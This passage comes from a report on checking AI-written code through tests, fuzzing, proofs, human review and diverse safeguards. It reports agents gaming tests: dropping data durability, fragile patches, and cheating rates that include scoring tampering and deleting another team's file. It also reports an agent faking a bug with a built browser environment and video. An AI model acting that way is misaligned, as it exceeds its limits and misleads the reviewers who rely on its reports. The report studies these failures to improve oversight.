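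Luu's results show that "the agent used fuzzing and all tests pass" is weak evidence that a program is correct. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, Kimi-K3 wrote its own checks for a component and then failed all four hidden security tests. Luu set out to imitate a user who has heard of a technique but doesn't know how to apply it, so that work didn't measure what agents could do under an expert tester.

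Tests can also pass when a repair is incomplete. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious, complex vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. Few patches closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without breaking something else. Some fixed only part of the flaw, and some added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The models may well have been trying to fix the flaw, but a test that replays one known attack will pass whether the patch fixes the flaw or blocks only that attack.

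### Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

An agent may also pass its tests in a way that nobody would accept as a solution. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store the data. The new version passed its tests. A test that writes a record and reads it back while the program is running doesn't show whether the record reached the disk. A tester has to cut the power between the write and the read to find out, and a team that takes storage for granted may not think of that.

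In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the seven lowest all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

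The test consists of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The rates therefore don't measure only how often agents game software tests. If the lowest rate carried over to programming, an agent that completed a thousand programming tasks would cheat on about eight of them, and a reviewer wouldn't know which ones.

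Agents may also learn to cheat from what they see around them. In a Harvard preprint, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In response, Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a code repository and had Claude Code work near it in 200 runs. Claude Code never copied the hack, but it never removed it either. Mawer concludes that a team's rules for accepting work pose more danger than the existing code. The trial was small and used only one tool, and unlike the preprint's agents, Claude Code did not watch a cheat succeed.

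Hidden tests are the usual defense against test-gaming. The team keeps some tests where the agent can neither read nor change them, so it can't write code that recognizes their inputs or edit the expected answers. The protection weakens if the agent can submit its program repeatedly and learn which tests failed each time, because it can then adjust the program until those tests pass without fixing the general fault. Teams can reduce this risk by reporting little detail about failures and by saving a final set of tests to run once. Hiding the tests doesn't help if they omit a requirement. For example, hidden tests that never cut the power can't detect that a database loses data in a power failure.

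Independently written tests address misreadings that the code and its tests would otherwise share. A person or another agent writes them from the requirement without looking at the code, so a wrong idea in the program can't pass directly into the tests. Two models may still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so a nurse or pharmacist would be a better choice than a second model to write the tests for the pump's daily limit.

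Documentation can serve as a partly independent source for what code should do. Anthropic built an agent that writes property-based tests for existing code after reading its type annotations, function names, comments and documentation. If a function is documented as returning a sorted list but doesn't, the test fails. This relies on someone other than the code's author having described the intended behavior. If one agent wrote both the code and its comments, the two are likely to agree even where both are wrong.

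Teams can also improve their tests each time a fault gets past them. matklad's rule is to treat the missed fault as a bug in the fuzzer, and to change the fuzzer until it finds that fault and others like it, before fixing the program and adding an example test. An agent left to itself is more likely to go straight to the fix and a single example test, since those are enough to make the failure go away.

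### Logic bugs

A *logic bug* occurs when a program breaks the particular rules it is supposed to follow, which often nobody has written down. The program doesn't crash or corrupt memory, so a fuzzer has nothing to detect.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using AI models to find logic bugs. The researchers ran each method three times on each of 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in four open-source projects, including SQLite and Zstd. In *agentic review*, the model reads the code and looks for flaws. In an *informal proof*, the model writes an argument in ordinary language that the code is correct, and a step it can't justify points to a possible bug. *Symbolic execution* runs the program on unknowns instead of specific values, so that a solver can look for values that break a rule. The fourth method is fuzzing with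 checks that the model wrote.

Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports the results for Anthropic's Mythos 5:

| Method | Bugs found when the model knew the broken rule (of 21) | Bugs found without it (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | 21 | 8 |
| Agentic review | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 | not reported |
| Fuzzing with model-written checks | 1 | not reported |

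Knowing the rule mattered more than the choice between review and proof. Both methods found nearly everything when the rule was given, but even the better one missed 10 of the 21 without it. Fuzzing did worse even though the model had been told what to check for. It is evidently much harder to turn a rule into a check that runs inside the program, and then find an input that violates it, than to see the violation in the code.

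*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* is more optimistic about combining models with fuzzing. It describes a loop in which a model writes its assumptions about a program and a fuzzer then tries to break them. If an assumption breaks, either the program or the assumption is wrong. This might avoid some of the problems in Anthropic's experiment, because the model can correct a poor first check once the fuzzer exposes its errors.

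The Anthropic study is small, and Antipov notes that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs. This probably exaggerates the improvement from Sonnet 4.5, which found one bug without hints, to Mythos 5.2, which found 15. The models also found 316 further bugs in older versions of the projects. Of these, 189 turned out to be known or already fixed, but the other 127 were neither, so memorization can't explain them.

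The researchers also applied the methods to current software. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs into it after a checker, the eBPF verifier, has accepted them as safe. Informal proofs exposed more than a hundred faults in the verifier, and nothing crashes at the moment it wrongly accepts a program. In one fault from 2020, the verifier drew a conclusion about a pointer from a comparison that covered only 32 bits, and so accepted a program with a dangerous memory access that could give a local user higher privileges.

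People still had to confirm some of the findings. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that reads freed memory even though the Rust compiler accepts it as safe. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, isn't a Rust expert, so he asked developers who were to check the program before he reported it. More candidate bugs were waiting for the same check, which was meant to spare Rust's maintainers a flood of poor reports.

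Category Labs had a similar experience with the fault that crashed one computer in its test network. Claude Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated trials when it had only the code and a design document. The company then gave the model a formal specification of the faulty function. It produced a bogus proof sketch when asked for one, but found the bug when asked for a counterexample. The company also reports that agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false claim, then find a counterexample as soon as they are asked for one. Its trials are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that a specification can be useful long before anyone has a proof, because asking an agent to look for counterexamples takes little effort.

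### The case for testing first

The argument for putting testing ahead of proof depends on who can check the result. Keles has more confidence in someone who claims to have found a bug than in someone who claims to have verified a system. A test supports the claim that the program goes wrong on at least one input, while a proof supports a claim about all inputs, which a mistake in any definition it relies on can invalidate.

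A bug report might record that the pump delivered 605 milligrams when set for a weight of 70 kilograms, a dose of 70 milligrams per kilogram and a maximum of 1 gram. A nurse with a calculator can see that this is wrong, and an engineer can reproduce the error on the device. To judge a theorem that the pump always gives the right dose, the same nurse would have to know what units the theorem uses, whether its integers wrap around, and which patients its precondition leaves out. Few people can do that, and checking the proof by machine doesn't remove the need for it.

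Keles thinks AI makes this worse. When verification took experts years, their reputations depended on proving something worth proving, and other experts studied the result closely. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than the same community can examine. Much software also has no complete definition of correctness. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose behavior engineers can specify precisely, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose comfort depends on who sits in it.

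The argument is persuasive about bug reports, but a bug report can only justify rejecting a program. A hospital that wants to use the pump needs some assurance that no serious fault remains, which is a *for all* claim whether it rests on a proof or on a clean set of tests. Clean tests also depend on definitions, namely the oracle and the choice of inputs, and Luu's four identical streams show that these can be wrong without anyone noticing. With a theorem, the assumptions are at least written down in one place. Keles is still very optimistic about proof where people state exactly what they have proved.

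Bug reports are also harder to check when agents write them. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a coding agent that claimed to have found the change that broke a feature, and made a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and discovered that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. This partly supports Keles, since one person could expose the fabrication by trying the program. But it took time and someone suspicious enough to check, and both are scarce when hundreds of reports arrive.

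Keles filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and personally sorted through as many as possible, but came to wonder whether faults that billions of users had never run into mattered. An outside tester can show that a fault exists, but deciding whether it matters takes someone who knows the system and what people use it for.

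## Human review and how to design it

Engineers use the word "review" for several jobs, including deciding whether a fault matters. On many software projects, one person does all of them at once by reading the changed lines and clicking "approve". Coding agents now produce changes faster than people can read them carefully, so teams have to choose which of these jobs need a person.

### Four jobs called review

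| Job | Example on the infusion pump | Can a machine take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Noticing that the 32-bit multiplication can wrap around | Largely |
| Judging the specification | Deciding whether the pump needs a daily maximum | No, but it can point out gaps |
| Accepting responsibility | Answering for the consequences if hospitals use this version | No |
| Keeping people able to understand the system | Making sure somebody can still repair the software in five years | No, but it can explain the code |

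AI already finds many faults that people miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects and 800 to one large company's private code, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. AI reviewers read the changes without being told that there was a bug, and the bug counted as found if it appeared among their five most serious comments. On the open-source changes, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 percent of the bugs. A model from five months earlier found 47.7 percent.

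The agent found 64.2 percent of the bugs that came to light only after the project had accepted the change. This is the more impressive result, because whatever review the project did had missed those bugs. But the agents did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that involve distant parts of the code. On the company's private code, detection fell by up to 25.5 percent, partly because more of the bugs there depended on knowledge that wasn't in the change. The score also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

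Whether a specification is right depends on what the hospital wants. An agent can explain in plain language what the specification guarantees and ask about cases it leaves out, but it would be guessing if it decided for itself whether there should be a daily maximum. An agent also can't take legal or professional responsibility, however skilled it is, because a court can't fine it and a manufacturer can't dismiss it.

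An agent can explain any part of the code on request, but that preserves people's ability to understand the system only if somebody learns from the explanation. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes that review has long trained newcomers and spread knowledge through a team. Some of the practitioners whose writing the paper analyzes worry that developers will stop building this understanding as AI takes over.

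### How many planted faults reviewers find

To measure reviewers, researchers plant known faults in a piece of code, ask developers to review it, and count how many report each fault.

In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a five-file code change with two planted faults. One fault left out membership level 2 from a discount meant for levels 2 to 4. The other, a missing "break" statement, doubled the cost of shipping to the UK. One group saw the file with the discount fault first and the file with the shipping fault last, and the other group saw the change with those two files swapped.

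Two other experiments used security flaws. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) gave each of 146 developers code with one of two flaws caused by a failure to check what users type. One was the well-known SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary field, and the other was less familiar. *Less is More* (2022) gave 150 developers a 160-line change that wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. Some participants had no special instructions, and others were told to look for security problems.

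| Planted fault | Condition | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | File shown first | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| Missing discount | File shown last | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Doubled shipping cost | File shown first | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Doubled shipping cost | File shown last | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| SQL injection | No warning | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Less familiar input flaw | No warning | 14 of 66 (21%) |
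| Password in the error log | No instructions | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Password in the error log | Told to look for security | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 | No instructions | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| MD5 | Told to look for security | 25 of 41 (61%) |

A reviewer therefore has roughly an even chance of noticing an ordinary fault in a short piece of code, but may have almost no chance of noticing a security flaw without looking for one. Of the 80 developers who missed the flaw in the 2021 experiment, only 20 found it on a second look, even after they were told that the code contained a vulnerability.

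The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake. Engineers who know their own product may do better, though they also have deadlines. All three experiments took place before agents wrote much code.

There is less evidence on how the size of a change affects review, and neither planted-fault experiment with several conditions varied the size. The order of the files clearly affected whether participants found the discount fault, although most believed that it hadn't. For the shipping fault, the difference was small enough to be chance. The same researchers examined 219,476 pull requests and found that the later a file appears, the fewer comments it receives. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) likewise describes earlier research in which attention falls in the later parts of a change. A bigger change has more of these later parts, so reviewers probably miss more in it.

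The effect of reading speed is even less certain. In *Less is More*, people who took longer were more likely to find the password in the log but not significantly more likely to notice MD5. In *First Come First Served*, time made no clear difference to whether people found either fault. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful.

### Automation bias and declining vigilance

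*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own checking. People then overlook problems that the aid doesn't flag, or follow its advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) observed both mistakes in a simulated flight task, where people with a reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people without one.

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called *vigilance decline*. In a 1940s experiment, Norman Mackworth asked observers to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. Reviewing a good coding agent's work is similar, since most changes are fine and faults become rarer as agents improve. This is only an analogy, though, since reading code takes more active thought than watching a dial.

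The closest evidence on automation bias in code review comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). In its experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with planted issues, either from scratch or starting from a review by GPT-4. Both groups found a median of 50 percent of the issues. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 percent on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. They mostly commented on the lines GPT-4 had flagged. They also saved no time and were about as confident as the developers who started from scratch.

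In a third condition, the starting review listed every planted issue, and developers usually reported all of them. Their results therefore depended mainly on how good the starting review was. The experiment was small, and it used GPT-4, which is now old, so a team that starts from a current AI review would probably find more faults in total. That is a reason to run the AI reviewer, but not to think that a person who reads its list afterwards adds much.

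Believing that AI wrote a change also affects how people review it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60 percent for more complex code, but didn't scan them any more thoroughly. The researchers didn't count the faults participants found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch seemed to come from a machine.

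If reviewers look at the tests instead of the code, seeing that the tests passed could make them less careful. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two AI-written patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. Everyone knew that both patches had passed the relevant tests, so the experiment couldn't show how that knowledge affected their reviews. Participants preferred patches that clearly explained how they fixed the vulnerability, kept the program's other functions intact and looked easy to install.

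The researchers then told participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the two patches. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few admitted that this was why. The preference for clear explanations is also risky, because language models write fluent explanations for wrong patches too. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in AI reviewers, which accepted misleading descriptions of a change.

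These habits matter because AI-assisted review is already common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 respondents, 82 percent of whom had used AI for review. Those who had were slightly more likely to report trouble with the volume of reviews. AI may add comments that people have to read, or people with too many reviews may be more likely to turn to AI.

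### Designs that answer these weaknesses

Telling each reviewer what to look for is the review design with the best experimental support, and one of the easiest to adopt. A single instruction about security raised detection of the password leak from 3 to 46 percent, and detailed checklists did not significantly improve on that. For the pump, one reviewer could check only units and dose limits, and another could check only what happens after a power failure.

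The evidence for **keeping changes small** is indirect. Human reviewers pay less attention to later files, and AI reviewers miss more bugs in larger changes. But splitting a change can hide a fault that arises only when the parts work together, so someone still has to review the whole. When a change can't be split, the author can put the riskiest file first, which the experiment on file order directly supports.

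**Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's opinion** should stop the AI's comments from steering the reviewer. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends showing the AI review only after the person has finished, but does not test that order. Working in that order saves no time, and developers may not like it. In a trial at the company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers mostly preferred to start from an AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A reasonable compromise is to require an independent judgement only for critical changes.

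**Sorting changes by risk** lets people spend their time where machines are weakest. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that AI review every change and that a person, the "Review Responsible", decide which ones also need human review. Yang and colleagues recommend putting more human and automated effort into complex changes. Their data support this, since agents miss most in complex changes, but they did not test whether sorting reduces faults in released software. A short change can also be dangerous, such as replacing the word "milligrams" with "micrograms" in the pump's code, so the sorting has to consider what the code controls as well as how much of it changes.

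**Reviewing specifications and interfaces instead of every line** would reduce reading the most. An interface is the part of a component that other components use, such as the dose function's inputs, result and contract. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes that people read no code or proofs for verified components. They would instead read perhaps 25 lines of formal specification in place of 5,000 lines of code, after automated checks had rejected vacuous specifications and skipped proofs. Hickey estimates that this would cut the human attention review needs by more than 90 percent.

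So far, only reasoning supports this proposal. Hickey has planned an experiment on how well engineers read such specifications but has no results yet. A reviewer who finds half the faults in ordinary code won't necessarily find a larger share in a page of logic, even with more time for each line. The proposal also does nothing to keep people familiar with the code. A team could reduce that risk by having engineers regularly study and explain a few components, which is plausible but also untested.

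**Planting faults** shows how well a team's reviewers are doing. Suppose engineers hide 20 faults in changes to a test copy of the pump's software. Reviewers find 12 of them, along with 9 real faults. If the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, the team can estimate how many real faults remain:

```
share of planted faults found   =  12 / 20   =  60%
estimated number of real faults =  9 / 0.60  =  15
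estimated real faults missed    =  15 − 9    =  6
```

With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 percent, so there could be between 11 and 23 real faults. The estimate is also too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to notice than the real ones. Teams can use old faults instead of inventing new ones, as did Yang and colleagues, who recommend that companies build such a benchmark from their own code. Experiments with planted faults can clearly measure how well reviewers find faults, but we don't know whether regular measurement makes reviewers more alert.

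Counting reviews is a poor substitute for measuring what they catch, because the easiest way for a reviewer to complete more reviews is to read less. A memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed". It says these counts have correlated well with results so far, but warns of harm if teams treat them as targets.

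**Two-person approval** requires two people to accept a change before it takes effect. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of finding a fault, together they have a 75 percent chance. The benefit is much smaller when neither is looking for that kind of fault. At the 3 percent detection rate for the password leak, two reviewers would have a 6 percent chance, and it would take about 20 to match one reviewer who knew to look for security problems. It is therefore better to give the two reviewers different tasks. Yang and colleagues cite research linking wider participation in review to fewer defects after release, but this correlation doesn't show that a second approval prevents faults.

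Teams also have to decide who counts as the second person. On public GitHub projects, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share of accepted agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. But for 40.1 percent of agents' changes, the only human reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. The developer who starts the agent also writes its instructions, so if they misunderstood the task, they will probably accept code with the same misunderstanding.

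Reviewers need the **power to stop a release** for any of these judgements to count. A reviewer who can only comment, or who needs a manager's permission to object, can find a fault and still see it reach patients. This argument rests on simple reasoning rather than empirical evidence. Reviewers will rarely use the power unless the team also gives them enough time and protects them when a delay proves unnecessary.

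### A named person for every critical change

Many engineers and managers believe that a named person must approve every critical change, whatever the results of automated checks. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, argue that people remain responsible even when automation is extensive, and that their work shifts toward steering, review and control.

The best reason to name an approver is that people who share responsibility can easily leave the checking to each other. In *Less is More*, three of the developers who missed the MD5 flaw said that finding it wasn't their job. One assumed that there would be a separate security assessment. Proofs, tests and several reviewers give each person on a team more reasons to assume that somebody else has checked. A named approver has to find out whether anyone did. Naming an approver also gives that person an incentive to refuse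 a doubtful change, and it lets investigators establish after an accident who knew what and why they accepted the risk. An agent can keep a record of its reasons, but it can't lose its job or professional license if those reasons were bad.

The usual objection to human review is that approval becomes a formality. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval of AI decisions a broken model because people are inconsistent and the process breaks down under repetition. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers of agents' changes approved more and commented less over time. The reviewers may have been approving out of habit, or the agents' work may have improved.

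Someone who approves 100 changes in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. The developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* took an average of 42 minutes to review one small program without AI, and they still missed about half the planted issues. An approver working at the faster pace has too little time to review changes carefully and mostly serves as the person to blame when one fails.

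The objection is a good reason not to make one person vouch for every line, but it doesn't rule out a narrower form of approval. The person who approves a hospital pump's software could sign a statement that the specification is the one the hospital agreed to, that the proofs and tests apply to this exact version, and that a specialist has examined each open problem. One person can check those claims in an afternoon and honestly take responsibility for them. It also helps to require these approvals only for changes that can hurt someone, so that there are few enough for approvers to consider each one carefully.

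### Did Amazon tighten human sign-off?

In early 2026, several news outlets reported that Amazon had tightened its rules for human approval after outages involving AI. Amazon has confirmed one new review requirement and denied another.

The first dispute concerns a disruption in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The Stack quotes an employee who told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem "without intervention". Amazon replied that the cause was a person's mistake in setting access permissions, which could have happened with any tool, and that the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. Although Amazon doesn't accept that AI was the cause, it said it had since tightened human approval by introducing "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use.

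The second dispute began in March, when Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about them. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had promised "controlled friction" in a note about changes to the most important systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that there were about 335 of these systems, and The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reported that the measures would last 90 days. Rogelberg (2026) covers the most specific claim, that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted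 changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because Amazon could have slowed down all changes to its most important systems for 90 days without a special rule for AI-assisted ones. But the claim about senior engineers and Amazon's denial can't both be right as stated, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is. There are no published figures on whether either measure reduced outages, so the case is evidence only of what a large company may do under pressure.

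Even Amazon's own account illustrates the limits of human approval. The AI's bad advice affected the website even though it had to go through a person first. A senior engineer's approval would have helped only if that engineer had checked the advice's source and noticed that the wiki was out of date.

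## Whether the safeguards fail together

The third premise of the case for combining proof, testing and review is that they miss largely different faults. But all three can miss the same fault. If nobody at the hospital mentions a maximum daily dose, the specification and the tests will omit it and the reviewer probably won't think of it either, in which case using all three safeguards protects the patient from that fault no better than using one.

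### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the model as a combination of diversity and defence in depth. Depth is the number of slices, and diversity keeps their holes in different places. Neighbouring slices of a real cheese have holes in nearly the same places, but the picture makes it easy to take diversity for granted.

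Suppose that each of three safeguards misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

```
0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1  =  0.001  =  0.1%
```

Now suppose that one fault in five is hard to find, and that each safeguard misses half of the hard faults and none of the others:

```
one safeguard:     0.2 × 0.5              =  0.1    =  10%
all three:         0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5  =  0.025  =  2.5%
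```

Each safeguard still misses 10 percent of faults, but 25 times as many faults get through all of them. Every fault that passes the first safeguard is now a hard one, so the second stops only half of what reaches it instead of nine tenths. A team that measured each safeguard separately couldn't tell the two cases apart. It would have to count the faults that two safeguards both miss, which make up 1 percent of all faults in the first case and 5 percent in the second.

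Safeguards can also do better than independence. If each misses a different tenth of the faults, nothing gets past even two of them.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence concerns *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

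Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 values each program produced with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

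Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but not for 180 degrees, which also makes a line. One program with this fault failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another program with the fault failed. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistakes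 to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the requirements, which an earlier project had already debugged.

About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that compilers and ordinary testing had already removed the mistakes only one programmer would make, leaving the ones that many people make. In any series of safeguards, hard faults would likewise make up a larger share of those that remain as the earlier safeguards remove more faults.

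The experiment used one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, but the one with the most real-time systems experience also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs.

### Why separate work doesn't give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out a reason to expect such results, which is that some inputs are harder than others. For any input, let *θ* be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on it. Two teams that never communicate both fail on that input with probability *θ*². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

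```
P(both fail)  =  average of θ²
              =  (average of θ)²  +  variance of θ
```

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. The same formula applies to safeguards if *θ* is the probability of missing a particular fault. In the example with hard and easy faults, the average is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04, so two safeguards both miss 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, or 5 percent, of faults.

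*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of flight-control software, for which landing in turbulent wind shear is harder than flying level in calm air. If one version of the software fails, the input was probably a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail too, even if a completely separate team wrote it.

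The formula assumes that all teams find the same inputs hard, an assumption that Littlewood and Miller later dropped. If two teams use different methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures how much the inputs that are hard for one team are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative, in which case the two teams' programs fail together less often than independence predicts.

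### What diversity is still worth

Knight and Leveson's result provoked a long argument. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. According to Popov and Strigini's *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, opponents believe that better engineering of a single version would bring similar benefits with less cost and complexity. Supporters reply that nobody has proved this, and that diversity is feasible and plainly helps.

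Much of the disagreement is about how much the method helps. Knight and Leveson claimed only that it may be less reliable than independence would imply. A review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, finds clear evidence of some gain but no agreement on how much. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't establish independence at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need. Engineers therefore have good reason to use diverse versions, but they can't justify estimating the combined failure rate by multiplying the rates of the individual versions.

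Proof, testing and review differ from the 27 versions because they examine one program by different methods. The experiment closest to this case comes from railway signalling, and Littlewood and colleagues reanalyzed its data. Students learned either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it. Then 27 readers and 36 testers examined two signalling programs, each with eight planted faults.

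| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By one reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| By one tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| By two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| By two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| By a reader and a tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| By a reader and a tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On the first program, the mixed pair of one tester and one reader did almost exactly as well as expected if their misses were independent, and on the second it did better. In the second program, 94 percent of testers but only 15 percent of readers missed one fault, while 81 percent of readers and 28 percent of testers missed another. On both programs, the mixed pair also did better than two people using the same method, even though readers did better than testers on average.

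Littlewood and colleagues prove that, in general, if two rounds of one method reduce a program's failure rate as much as two rounds of another, then one round of each reduces it more, unless exactly the same faults are hard for both methods to detect. A team that already has one AI reviewer for its pump software should therefore usually add property-based tests before adding a second AI reviewer.

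This is encouraging for the third premise, but the experimenters chose only faults that either method could in principle detect. That excluded faults neither can detect, such as a dose limit missing from the requirements. Sixteen faults are also too few for a precise estimate, and the experiment didn't include formal proof.

### A channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which engineers may multiply two probabilities after all. The work grew out of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

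For an infusion pump, channel A could be the main dosing program, and channel B a small separate device that cuts power to the motor when the delivered amount reaches the patient's limit. A patient gets an overdose only if both fail. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Their argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail on a given occasion only if A fails on that occasion and B is imperfect.
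2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every occasion. Once the two probabilities are known, A's failure on one occasion gives no further information about it, so the probabilities multiply.

```
P(system fails)  ≤  P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
```

This result holds even when some inputs are harder than others. A hard input makes an imperfect channel more likely to fail, but it has no effect on whether a channel is perfect.

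In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and people's estimates of them can be wrong for the same reason. For example, if A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate allowance for causes common to both channels. Suppose A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, and the allowance is 1 in 100,000:

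```
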